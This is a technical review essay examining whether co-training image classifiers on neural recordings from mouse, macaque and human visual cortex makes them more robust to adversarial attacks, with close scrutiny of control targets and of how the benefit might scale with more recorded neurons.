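If a V1-like spectrum were important for robustness, networks made robust by other means might acquire it. Kong and colleagues tested this in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*. They first estimated the spectrum of 166 macaque V1 neurons and found an exponent close to 1, though they caution that the sample is small. The older method they used also tends to underestimate the exponent.

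They then compared adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with ordinary ones. The robust versions had slightly higher exponents across their layers, as the smoothness argument predicts, but the exponents were still far below 1. Adversarial training therefore made the networks substantially more robust while moving their spectra only slightly closer to that of V1.

Kong and colleagues made a wider comparison of 40 ImageNet networks, 14 of them trained for robustness. They measured each network's accuracy under attack, the exponent of its most V1-like layer, and how well its features predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons to individual images. Accuracy under attack correlated more strongly with the prediction of V1 responses (0.772, or about 60% of the variance in a linear fit) than with the exponent (0.362, or 13%). Only the correlation with the exponent depended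 on the regression method used to choose the V1-like layer.

This is the best evidence that the spectrum and robustness don't always go together, and it favors the image-specific part of V1 activity, but it is only a correlation. Adversarial training may change a network's features in ways that improve both robustness and V1 prediction. Also, because the networks fall into two distinct groups, the difference between the groups could account for much of the relationship.

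### Fixed correlations without brain data

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness*, used even less information from the brain. Correlations between biological neurons tend to stay the same over long periods, even when this limits learning. Shah and Raj built a layer with the same property but let the network learn the pattern of correlations from its own task, so the training used no measured correlations or spectra.

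The layer first computes its activity a from the input x in the usual way. It then adjusts a over 16 steps to reduce

‖a − φ(Wa + b)‖² + λ‖x − Va − c‖²

where W, V, b and c are learned and fixed after training, and φ sets negative values to zero. The diagonal of W is zero, so the first term is small when each neuron's activity can be predicted from the others. The second term keeps enough information in a to reconstruct the input. A perturbation that pushes the neurons into an unusual combination should therefore be partly undone.

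Shah and Raj compared networks containing this layer with ordinary networks of similar size on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), and recordings of spoken digits. They averaged their results over five seeds.

| Data | L-infinity budget | Ordinary network, accuracy under attack (%) | Fixed correlations, accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 52.6 | 54.8 |
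| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 39.2 | 46.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| Spoken digits | 0.0001 | 20.7 | 32.2 |

Shah and Raj claim higher accuracy at every perturbation size, but the MNIST result at 0.05 contradicts this, and none of the MNIST differences without adversarial training is marked as significant. The gains on the other two datasets are more convincing. On Fashion-MNIST, cases such as a rise from 1.0% to 2.8% inflate the average relative improvement of 117%, and the average absolute gain was about 4 points.

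The experiment does not show whether the fixed correlations cause the gain. The layer also reconstructs its input and computes its output in 16 extra iterative steps, which may make gradients less useful to an attacker. Shah and Raj name AutoAttack in one place and only Auto-PGD in another, and Auto-PGD alone would be a weaker check for gradient masking. A better baseline would be a layer with the same 16 steps and reconstruction term but no correlation term.

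### How a spectral target could replace recordings

No experiment has yet compared a spectral target with V1 recordings on the same test. Nassar and colleagues did not train a network on recorded responses, so we cannot calculate how much of the gain from brain data their spectral target reproduces. Their success on MNIST does not show whether the spectrum would recover any of the gain that mouse data produced on CIFAR-10.

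If a spectral penalty recovered all of that gain at the same clean accuracy, engineers would not need responses to particular images to get that much robustness. They could reuse a spectrum measured once from a recording of a large population of neurons. Even that recording would be unnecessary if a search over exponents found one that worked equally well.

This would not show that the mouse-trained network owed its robustness to its spectrum. To check, researchers could measure that network's spectrum, then train another network on the same recordings with a penalty that keeps its spectrum the same as an ordinary network's. If the robustness gain remained, the spectrum could not be the main cause. The spectrum would be a serious candidate if the gain disappeared while the network still matched the mouse similarities on new images.

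If the spectral penalty failed to help, the result would be just as hard to interpret without further controls. The penalty allows the network's variance to come from fine detail, so the spectrum might help only in combination with the right features. Researchers could test this by training a network with both the recordings and the spectral penalty.

One obstacle is the large batch size required. Nassar and colleagues used batches 1.5 times as large as the widest layer, because smaller batches give poor estimates of the eigenvalues. An early layer of the usual ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 has 64 filters at 32 by 32 positions, or 65,536 values, so the same rule would require batches of about 98,000 images, nearly twice the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Penalizing the spectrum of a random sample of 2,000 of those values would reduce the batch to 3,000 images, but would constrain the rest of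 the layer less tightly.

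## Do recordings from monkey IT and human visual cortex pass the same tests?

Recordings from human visual cortex pass the tests used for V1. Networks trained on fMRI responses resisted adversarial attacks better than an ordinary network, while networks trained on mismatched responses or on the outputs of an untrained network did not. But these tests are too weak for late visual areas, because neurons in IT signal an object's category, and shuffling the images removes that information along with everything else. A target built from category labels might produce the same gain in robustness, and no published experiment seems to have ruled this out.

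### Matching a late layer to macaque IT

The main monkey study is *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, by Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022). They used implanted electrodes to record from IT in six macaques, then fine-tuned CORnet-S so that a late layer resembled the recordings while the network kept its accuracy at recognizing objects. CORnet-S is from the same family as CORnet-Z, which Federer and colleagues used. Fine-tuning changed every layer, not just the one they compared with IT.

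The loss used centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each pair of images i and j, let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the two lists of IT responses after subtracting each site's average, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same quantity for the network's features. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products, so it equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. It gives the most weight to the directions in which responses vary most, and in IT some of those directions separate categories.

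Suppose two IT sites respond to two animals and two cars. With each site's average subtracted, the responses are (3, 1) and (3, −1) for the animals and (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) for the cars. The first site separates animals from cars, and the second separates the images within each category. A network that gives every animal a 1 and every car a −1 doesn't distinguish images within a category, yet its CKA with the two sites is 144 / √(1,312 × 16), or 0.99. If both sites varied by the same amount, the CKA would still be 0.71. A network can therefore match much of an IT target by grouping images into categories.

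Dapello and colleagues produced a set of networks that varied in their similarity to IT. They measured that similarity on animals held out from training and on two image sets with different statistics. Networks more similar to IT matched human behavior on individual images more closely and were more robust to adversarial attacks.

Testing on held-out monkeys improves on most V1 experiments, because a network that had only fitted one monkey's noise would not resemble another monkey's IT. But every monkey's IT separates animals from cars, so a network that had learned only the object categories could also pass.

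Stronger regularization could explain the relation between brain-likeness and robustness, as it could in the similar analysis of V1 by Safarani and colleagues. The correlation also doesn't show what share of the robustness gain a control reproduces. The controls for this experiment, random Gaussian numbers and IT responses shuffled across images, can test whether any second training target would have the same effect, but not whether category information alone would, because neither control retains it.

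In the example, swapping the responses to one animal and one car lowers the CKA between the target and the true categories from 0.99 to 0.11 or 0, depending on the pair. A shuffled IT target therefore pushes the network away from the grouping that its classification loss requires. A shuffled V1 target has less of this effect, because V1 responses contain little category information even before shuffling. If shuffled IT data did badly, this conflict could be part of the reason.

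Dapello and colleagues found that the gains in robustness and in the match to human behavior carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the IT training set. This limit may be their most informative result. There is no reason to expect it from a generic regularizer, so it is evidence that the content of the training target mattered. But a target made from labels would probably produce the same limit, and so might extra training on images of the covered categories, which a control network could receive without any brain target.

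### Seven regions of human visual cortex

The human data have clearer controls. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024), Shao, Ma and colleagues trained separate networks on fMRI responses from seven regions. They revised the paper in 2025 as *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*.

Shao and colleagues used recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution fMRI. Their main analysis uses data from one person, who had viewed 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times. For each of seven brain regions, they trained a ResNet18 to predict the responses to 8,859 of these photographs and tested it on the other 982. They then used the seven models to generate targets for a new set of images, drawn from 50 ImageNet categories.

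Each classifier was another ResNet18 with two outputs, one for the label and one for the predicted brain response, both placed after the last convolutional block. This is response prediction, the form of co-training that Safarani and colleagues used, but applied here to a late layer. The researchers removed the brain-response output after training, so the attacks could use only the classification output.

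Shao and colleagues compared the seven networks with four baselines:

| Network | Source of the target | Learnable? | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No second target | – | Baseline |
| Random | Untrained network shown the same image | Yes | About baseline |
| V1-shuffle | V1 model shown a different image | No | About baseline |
| TO-shuffle | TO model shown a different image | No | About baseline |
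| V1, V2 | Predicted responses | Yes | Above baseline |
| V4 | Predicted responses | Yes | Higher |
| LO, VO, PHC | Predicted responses | Yes | Higher still |
| TO | Predicted responses | Yes | Highest |

Among the later regions, LO responds to shapes, VO to objects and PHC to scenes. TO lies further forward than LO on the side of the brain.

The three controls were about as robust as the ordinary network, so their reproduced share is close to zero. Shao and colleagues show the accuracies only as curves, so a more exact figure isn't possible. The order of the regions stayed the same in five white-box evaluations, including AutoAttack, and with data from three other people. It also held when a decoder used the networks' features to write captions. The white-box attacks are much stronger than the single-step test that Pirlot and colleagues applied to monkey V1 data, and they make gradient masking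 an unlikely explanation.

The robustness score was accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, which can favor a less accurate network. A classifier that falls from 80% to 40% scores 0.50, and one that falls from 60% to 33% scores 0.55, although the first is still right more often under attack. Reporting absolute accuracy beside the ratio would show whether this matters here.

### Which of the human controls is informative?

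The two shuffled controls are weaker tests than they seem. During training, the predictive model received a randomly chosen image instead of the one given to the classifier, so the target was unlearnable. Under response prediction, a control with an unlearnable target has almost no effect on the network. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found that the features of the shuffled networks stayed close to those of the ordinary network.

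The untrained network is the better control because its responses are learnable, and the V1 studies had no target of this kind. In the same comparison, the network trained on these random responses was the only baseline whose features differed from the others. The target therefore changed the network without making it more robust, which is good evidence against the idea that any learnable second target improves robustness.

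In their 2026 study of spatial frequencies, Shao and colleagues describe this control differently, as alignment to "unstructured noise signals", which suggests numbers unrelated to the image. Either the description is loose or the control changed in the revised experiment. They report five training runs per condition, with no gain for the random and shuffled controls. If those runs used real noise, only the original version provides evidence from a learnable control.

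An untrained network also has no learned features. Its failure shows that a target needs more than a consistent dependence on the image, but any trained visual system, biological or artificial, might provide what is missing. Training a network on the late features of another classifier would test this directly.

### Why the later regions did better

The rise in robustness from V1 to TO is a kind of control, because every region supplies real brain data. Generic fMRI-like noise can't explain why one region works better than another. However, the regions differ in more than their place in the visual hierarchy.

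TO had a higher noise ceiling (an estimate of how much of the fMRI signal depends on the image) and a more accurate predictive model. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether TO did best because of what it encodes or because its signal was cleaner. The question matters more because TO is a motion-sensitive area that researchers seldom study for object recognition. It would help to separate the explanations if researchers repeated the experiment with a TO model trained on fewer photographs, so that it predicts no better than the V1 model.

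The position of the brain loss also differs. In the human study, all seven targets acted on the end of the classifier, where we would expect features like those of late visual areas. Federer and colleagues' V1 target helped in an early block but not in later ones, so the V1-guided network in the human study may have done worse than the TO-guided one partly because its target was applied too late in the network. Applying each region's target to several layers would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of layer.

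The image categories may also have helped. Shao and colleagues chose the 50 ImageNet categories to resemble the photographs the person had viewed. When they tested the method on CIFAR-100, the regions ranked in the same order but the gains were smaller. They suggest the gains were smaller because CIFAR-100 images are small. Another possible explanation, based on the monkey results, is that the benefit weakens for categories the recordings didn't cover.

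### Weight decay as a rival regularizer

Shao and colleagues also compared brain data with weight decay, a generic regularizer that penalizes large filter weights. They trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay to cover roughly the same range of smoothness as the brain-guided networks. They measured smoothness by searching the neighborhood of each image for the steepest slope of the classification loss.

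Weight decay could make the loss about as smooth as brain data did, and it improved robustness to white-box attacks. The brain-guided networks had two other advantages. They relied more on shape than on texture in images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, and they were less vulnerable to perturbations computed for the ordinary network, even at the same level of smoothness.

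That second advantage is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The networks with weight decay had features very similar to those of the ordinary network, so perturbations made for the ordinary network were bound to work well on them. The result still supports Shao and colleagues' narrower claim that brain data changed the representation in a way that weight decay did not. A better test of robustness would compare white-box accuracy at matched clean accuracy, using both weight decay and an input-gradient penalty as controls.

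### Shuffling monkey data from three areas at once

The results are less favorable for common corruptions. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) matched three blocks of CORnet-Z to recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT. The IT data came from 168 sites and 3,200 images. The networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on 19 types of corruption, with ten seeds per network and the same starting weights for each comparison.

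They began with deep CCA, the correlation loss that Pirlot and colleagues had used for V1. Matching IT alone improved robustness to pixelation and JPEG compression but to none of the other 17 corruptions. Matching all three areas improved none. They then tried two losses from self-supervised learning, in which networks learn without labels:

| Loss, all three areas | Corruptions with a gain | Effect of randomizing the neural data |
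|---|---|---|
| Deep CCA | 0 of 19 | Large |
| InfoNCE | 2 of 19 | None |
| VICReg | 4 of 19 | Mild |

InfoNCE trains the network to match each image with the brain response it evoked rather than with responses to other images in the batch. VICReg makes the representations of each image and its brain response similar while keeping the features varied and uncorrelated.

Jain and colleagues conclude that two of the three losses depend on more than the distribution of the data. I read the same table less optimistically. Deep CCA was the most sensitive to randomizing the data, but with all three areas it gave no gain, so its sensitivity shows at most that wrong data do harm. InfoNCE gave a small gain that didn't depend on real data, which implies that the control reproduced close to 100% of it. Only VICReg showed both a gain and sensitivity to the data, and the sensitivity was mild.

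VICReg needs its own control because two of its three terms don't compare the network with the brain. One raises the variance of each feature when it falls too low, and the other penalizes covariance between features. In these experiments, their weights were 2 and 1, and the comparison term's weight was 2. They affect the classifier indirectly, because they act on ten numbers that a small added network computes from each block. Training with those two terms alone would show how much of the gain depends on having a brain target, real or randomized.

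Dapello and colleagues and the human studies measured resistance to adversarial attacks, while Jain and colleagues used a different kind of test. IT data could help a network resist attacks but do little against blur or fog. CORnet-Z is also shallow and reached only about 45% accuracy on clean images, so it may have had little capacity to match three brain areas while also classifying images.

### A control that keeps the categories

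Shuffling responses across all images is a reasonable first control for V1, but for IT the shuffle should stay within categories. If an experimenter swaps the responses to two animals but never assigns an animal's response to a car, the target still contains the brain's category structure. In the four-image example, swapping the two animals' responses leaves the CKA between the target and the true categories at 0.99.

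The expected error shows what a network can still learn. Let t be a site's response, c the category of the image and m_c the site's average for that category. Once the responses are shuffled within categories, nothing else about the image predicts t, so a network's prediction g(x) has an expected squared error of

E[(t − g(x))²] = variance of t within categories + E[(g(x) − m_c)²]

After a shuffle within categories, the best prediction is the category average. Suppose a site fires at an average of 60 spikes per second for faces and 20 for cars, both are equally common, and the variance within each category is 100. After a full shuffle, the network's best prediction is 40 for every image, with a mean squared error of 100 + 20² = 500. After a shuffle within categories, it can predict 60 for faces and 20 for cars, and the error falls to 100. With real data, the error can fall below 100 if the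 network learns why one face drives the site harder than another. Any extra robustness from using real data instead of data shuffled within categories depends on what the neurons encode about individual images.

Several related targets would answer different questions:

| Target | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Same-category pairs 1, all others 0 | Category membership | The brain, and any relation between categories |
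| Average IT response per category | The brain's arrangement of categories | Differences between images in a category |
| IT responses shuffled within categories | The arrangement, and the spread within categories | The link to each image beyond its category |
| Late features of another classifier | Learned, image-dependent features | The brain |

The ordinary network can't substitute for a control trained on a second target made from the labels, even though it already learns from those labels. Its classification loss only requires the correct label to score highest. It doesn't require two cats to have nearly identical features, or cats to lie closer to dogs than to trucks. A target applied to a late layer can impose either requirement, and both could plausibly move images further from the boundaries between labels.

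The control is especially important for monkey IT because of the dataset. *Monkey upload* used V4 and IT responses to 3,200 images, apparently the same public collection that *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes as 400 images in each of eight classes, including faces, cars and fruits. After mean subtraction, the eight category averages span at most seven dimensions. The deep CCA loss compares only ten dimensions, so a target containing only category information could in principle supply seven of them.

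The baselines in the 2024 study by Shao and colleagues do not include a label-derived target, and no one appears to have published one for IT co-training. The nearest result is from 2026, when Shao and colleagues reported that giving networks only coarse geometric properties of the human representation was enough to reproduce the robustness benefit "qualitatively". If coarse geometry mostly means the arrangement of categories, detailed responses to each image contribute less than the shuffled controls imply. But the geometry still came from a brain, and the size of the benefit could differ considerably even if the match is qualitative.

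Another sign in the same study that categories matter is that networks of every type, including ordinary ones, resembled TO more closely than they resembled V1 or V4. Shao and colleagues suggest that late regions cluster images by category, which a classifier also learns to do. However, brain-guided networks matched the human geometry more closely than ordinary networks did, so the labels in the usual classification loss don't account for all of the match. The missing control would test whether a stronger use of the labels could close the gap.

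Training on the late features of another classifier would be an easy control to add, ideally with a standard network as one teacher and an adversarially trained network as another. If IT data helped more than the standard teacher but much less than the adversarially trained one, the recordings would be useful but not the best available training signal.

No EEG study with an untrained-network control and shuffled controls seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

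### Are IT neurons themselves robust?

All of these experiments assume that late visual areas are robust and that networks can learn this robustness from them. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether the monkey brain is robust in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*. They recorded from 21 sites in IT and searched for small image changes that would alter each site's firing as much as possible.

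An attacker can't compute gradients through a brain, so Guo and colleagues used a model of it. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet50 and fitted its features to the IT sites. Each day they did the following:

1. They computed perturbations that should raise or lower each site's response in the model.
2. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed images.
3. They retrained the model on the recorded responses and prepared a new set of images for the next day.

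After six days, the smallest perturbations changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much as they had on the second day. A better model might have produced perturbations with even larger effects, so the results are a lower limit on how sensitive the neurons are.

Guo and colleagues compared the sensitivity of neurons and artificial units by dividing the largest change in response caused by a perturbation by the standard deviation of responses across ordinary images. If a site's responses to ordinary images have a standard deviation of 20 spikes per second and a perturbation moves its response from 50 to 80, its sensitivity is 1.5.

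IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units in the last layer of an ordinary ResNet50. This supports co-training, because IT has a stability that an ordinary network lacks. However, the units of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites, so adversarial training can produce stable individual units without monkey recordings.

Guo and colleagues found that a perturbation with an L2 size of 1, barely noticeable to a person, was enough to change the firing of IT sites. Spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would change each value by about two-thirds of one of the 255 brightness steps. At an average size of about 4, a perturbed image from a site's least preferred category could drive the site as strongly as images from its most preferred category. At a size of 10, such perturbed images produced 310 spikes per second, compared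 with 216 for the most preferred category.

Single sites in IT can respond quite differently to images that look the same. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that such images probably evoke similar neural responses.

The brain recognizes objects from the activity of many neurons, and a population may be stable even when individual neurons are not. The averaging formula that Mao and colleagues derived for several tasks gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Averaging 168 equally sensitive sites would reduce sensitivity 13-fold if the sites' gradients with respect to the pixels were uncorrelated, but only about threefold if the correlation were 0.1.

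But artificial networks use populations too. For the 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet50, the same correlation of 0.1 also gives about a threefold reduction, because beyond a certain number of units the correlation sets the limit. Pooling therefore gives the brain an advantage only if IT neurons have less correlated weaknesses than artificial units, or if later areas combine them better. Guo and colleagues computed each perturbation for one site, so those results alone do not show whether either condition holds. Their electrode arrays covered many sites at once, so they could check how a perturbation aimed at one site affected the others. A more direct test would attack a category decoder that reads all the sites together.

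Perturbations computed for an artificial network rarely fool people, but this is weak evidence that human vision is robust, because the perturbations were not computed for people. Researchers apply the same standard to networks, where resisting a transferred attack is weak evidence of robustness.

Even if IT is robust, robust networks do not necessarily resemble it. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, category decisions decoded from V4 and IT responses had a correlation of 0.57 between two monkeys, but an average of only 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 standard networks. Adversarial training did not bring networks closer to the monkeys. By contrast, *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* found that adversarial robustness was the only measure of generalization that predicted how well networks matched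 neural responses to naturalistic images. The first measure uses only the part of a response that separates two categories, while the second uses the whole response, so a robust network could predict the neurons better overall and still categorize objects differently from the monkeys.

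## What do the controls imply for recording more neurons?

Recording more neurons to improve robustness is worthwhile only if the advantage of real brain data over control targets grows with the amount of data. No one seems to have measured whether it does. Most published curves show that more recordings help a model predict neurons, but a network could get better at this without becoming more robust.

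### The case for larger recordings

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for large-scale neural recording. It proposes building "sensory digital twins", models that predict an animal's responses to a wide range of stimuli. With enough data, a twin might share the animal's robustness. Researchers could then use the twin to train other networks, or work out what makes it robust and build the same principle into AI systems.

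They know of no attempt to train a network purely to imitate neural data at scale and then test it with adversarial attacks, and they call the direct path from neural data to robust networks "rather narrow". They also object that most co-training studies compare brain-trained networks with ordinary networks rather than robust ones. But their table of results leaves out the shuffled controls. For example, it lists the 22.5% that mouse data added to accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images but not the smaller gain from shuffled data.

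The Enigma Project at Stanford is already working at a much larger scale. According to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, it aims to train a single model on neural activity, visual input and behavior together. Andreas Tolias, who co-leads the project, also co-authored *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Stanford's *Andreas Tolias* profile lists more robust and trustworthy AI among the aims of his work.

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project recorded more than 2.3 million neurons in total, over 323 sessions with 73 mice. That is about 7,100 neurons per session, slightly fewer than in each scan of the 2019 mouse experiment. The total has grown because the project ran about 40 times as many sessions. Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, an interview with the team, mentions "more than 300 mice", which probably means sessions. In April 2026, Willeke and colleagues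 promised to release the full dataset within six months.

Enigma does not seem to have published what its recordings cost. Willeke and colleagues thank the James Fickel Enigma Project Fund without naming a sum. Two other figures give some idea of the funding for related work, though neither is the price of recordings that would make classifiers robust. The Simons Foundation is giving $8 million a year for ten years to a collaboration on how brains respond to opportunities to act, with Tolias as one of its investigators, according to Stanford Medicine's *Unraveling mysteries of human behavior*. Flourish, a startup developing brain-inspired AI to reduce power use, raised $500 million in June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

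### A model of mouse cortex as a source of responses

A recording session ends after an hour or a few hours, but a model fitted to the session can go on predicting responses to new images. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built such a model for mouse visual cortex. It has four parts:

- A perspective module works out what the mouse saw, given the position of its eyes.
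- A modulation module represents its running and pupil size.
- A core turns the video and the animal's state into visual features.
- A readout predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of those features.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the rest of the model to new mice. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse gave a median correlation of 0.65 between predicted and recorded responses, after correcting for noise. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with types of stimulus missing from its training data, including still photographs.

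The model is attractive for co-training because it can supply targets for an almost unlimited number of images. An experimenter could run all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through it and obtain about 1.25 billion pairwise similarities, 100 times as many as in the 2019 matrix. Wang and colleagues have published their code. Meta has released TRIBE v2, which predicts human brain responses to sights, sounds and language.

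However, predicting responses to more images adds no new information about the brain. Every prediction depends on the same 900 minutes of video and the assumptions about vision built into the model's architecture. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the explainable variance unpredicted (1 − 0.65² = 0.58). Because the model is an artificial network, its responses to adversarial images may also differ from a mouse's. In earlier mouse and monkey experiments, networks gained more robustness from predicted responses than from recorded ones, so using the larger model is a sensible next step, but it needs the same controls.

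### Neurons, images, repeats and brain areas

"More data" can mean more neurons, more images, more repeats of each image or more brain areas. These cost different amounts, and we can infer little about one from evidence about another.

| What increases | Available evidence | Outcome | Robustness measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, with sessions and mice | 8 to 323 mouse sessions | Prediction of neural activity | No |
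| Images, or recording time | Ten studies of mouse and macaque | Explained variance | No |
| Repeats | Simulated noise in an artificial teacher | Accuracy under attack | Yes, but without brain data |
| Brain areas | Seven human regions, one at a time | Accuracy under attack | Yes, but at one data volume |

Willeke and colleagues trained models on nested sets of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions, and tested them on the same seven mice. In one test, the models predicted neurons' activity from the video and the activity of 256 other neurons. For a model with 5 million parameters, the correlation between predictions and single-trial responses rose from 0.27 with 8 sessions to 0.35 with 323, or about 0.015 each time the number of sessions doubled. Larger models gained more from the additional data, but increasing model size beyond 80 million parameters hardly helped.

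The curve doesn't isolate the effect of neurons, because new sessions also add new mice, stimuli and recording time. Willeke and colleagues describe the gains from larger datasets as modest and suggest that many neurons carry redundant information. The smallest collection already contained about 60,000 neurons, roughly as many as the 2019 mouse target. A similarity target may gain even less than prediction. Averaging over more neurons reduces the random error in each similarity. Once that error is small compared with the differences between image pairs, adding more neurons of the same kind changes the target very little.

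**Images.** Mineault and colleagues combined ten studies and found that the share of explainable variance a model captures follows an S-shaped curve:

explained share = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, a and c are fitted constants, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. They project that reaching 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 in mouse V1 and 26 in macaque V4. The V4 figure matters most for robustness, since later areas did better in the human experiments. A single session with current electrodes lasts at most 3 or 4 hours, so V4 would require recording over many days.

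These times assume that researchers are fitting individual neurons. Improving the shared core is much slower. For one set of mouse data, Mineault and colleagues estimate a at 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core, where the data volume is recording time multiplied by the number of neurons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data multiplies the odds, explained share / (1 − explained share), by 2ᵃ. The readout's odds more than double, but the core's rise by only 11%. Raising the best share that the core allows from 0.8 to 0.9 means raising the odds from 4 to 9, which would take

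(9/4)^(1/0.15) ≈ 220

times as much data. The estimate comes from a single study and concerns prediction only, but it suggests that the last improvements to a core could be very expensive.

Showing images faster is easier than recording for longer. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, mice viewed between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images at 7.5 per second. At that rate, the largest set takes just under two hours to show and has about ten times as many images as the 2019 experiment.

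**Repeats.** Averaging R responses to the same image divides the variance of the noise by R, but each repeat takes time that could go to a new image. Suppose a readout has p weights and the experiment has N images, each shown R times. If N is much larger than p and the noise variance is s², noise adds a prediction error of roughly

p × (s²/R) / N = ps² / (NR)

The product NR is the total number of presentations, so showing 6,000 images once gives the same error from noise as showing 600 images ten times. But the 6,000 images cover far more of what the animal might see. Repeats are still needed to measure how reliable the neurons are, and to use recorded responses as targets without a predictive model.

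Mineault and colleagues used a simulation to measure how noise affects robustness. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to match the internal similarities of an adversarially trained teacher, which improved the network's accuracy under attack. Adding noise to the teacher's activity shrank the improvement and eventually eliminated it. This result is the closest thing to a curve showing how robustness varies with data quality, and it is a good argument for better recordings. It doesn't show that a brain has as much robustness to transfer as the artificial teacher did.

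The advantage of later regions in the human fMRI experiments may partly reflect cleaner signals. For macaque IT, Mineault and colleagues list accuracy gains from the experiment by Dapello and colleagues, which used 188 neurons and 2,880 images. Under an L-infinity attack of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, the gain was 20.9% on images like those used in training. On a different image collection, with an attack twice as large, it was 11.1%. Both figures come from the same amount of neural data, so they don't show how the gain changes as more is recorded.

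The table's largest gain, 37.1%, came from putting a fixed model of V1 in front of an ImageNet classifier. Mineault and colleagues list recordings from only 102 neurons for this model. The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but the result suggests that how researchers use neural data may matter more than how much they have.

### Scaling the classifier does not replace scaling the recordings

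Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested whether training larger classifiers on more photographs could produce brain-like networks without more recordings. They trained over 600 networks, varying the network size and the number of labeled images, and compared each network with a fixed set of recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT and with behavioral data from primates. They measured how well the networks matched the neurons and the behavior (alignment), but did not measure robustness.

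With C as the training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, they fitted these curves:

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioral alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Neural alignment levels off at 0.48, while behavioral alignment approaches a perfect score of 1. It does so extremely slowly, since halving the remaining distance to 1 takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much compute. Alignment with IT improved more with scale than alignment with V1 did.

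The alignment ceiling of 0.48 is a reasonable argument for recording more neurons. If more photographs cannot make a network match the neurons any better, new recordings might help, and Gokce and Schrimpf suggest co-training with brain data. But a network above that ceiling might not be more robust. When Gokce and Schrimpf briefly trained some of their networks on adversarial images, alignment improved along the existing curves. This shows that robust training can increase alignment, but recording more neurons to improve robustness depends on the reverse, that increasing alignment makes networks more robust.

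### The slope of the gap

Suppose a network trained on n neurons has robustness R(n), and a network trained on a control target of the same size has robustness C(n). The gap is

D(n) = R(n) − C(n)

Funders will look at whether R rises with n, but C may rise too, because a larger target can act as a stronger regularizer whatever it contains. In both of the invented cases below, an ordinary network classifies 30% of damaged images correctly, and the brain-trained networks give the same results in each case.

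| Neurons | Real target (%) | Control, case 1 (%) | Gap, case 1 | Control, case 2 (%) | Gap, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 39 | 5 | 36 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 48 | 43 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

In the first case, the extra 99,000 neurons seem to add 8 points, but the control also gains 8 points. A lab that already had 1,000 real neurons could fill the rest of the target with 99,000 shuffled ones. If the two benefits are additive, this mixed target would give the control's 43% plus the 5 points from real data, or 48%, with no new recordings. In the second case, the mixed target would give 37 + 5 = 42%. Recording the extra neurons would then add 48 − 42 = 6 points, which is how much the gap between real data and the control has widened.

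In the first case, real data keep a 5-point advantage even though the reproduced share rises from 5/10 (0.50) to 13/18 (0.72). The share alone can therefore make it look as if the advantage is shrinking. A constant gap is a reason to keep using existing recordings, but not to make more.

A widening gap isn't always enough either. If the real target improved from 40% to 41% while the control fell from 35% to 30%, the gap would grow from 5 to 11 points, yet the new recordings would have added only one. No one would choose the larger control when the smaller real target works better. When recording increases from n to m neurons, its value is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

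value = min[R(m) − R(n), D(m) − D(n)]

The formula is still based on the assumption that the benefits of real and control targets are additive. Training on the mixed target tests this directly, and its result should replace the formula's estimate wherever the two differ.

Measuring a change in the gap takes many networks because the comparison involves four averages. If results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of s, detecting a change of δ takes about 31.4 × s² / δ² seeds for each of the four conditions. With s = 1 point, detecting a 6-point change takes one or two seeds per condition, though estimating s takes a few more. Detecting a 1-point change takes 32 seeds per condition, or 128 networks in all. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison with separate groups of animals.

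### Could better data overturn the existing results?

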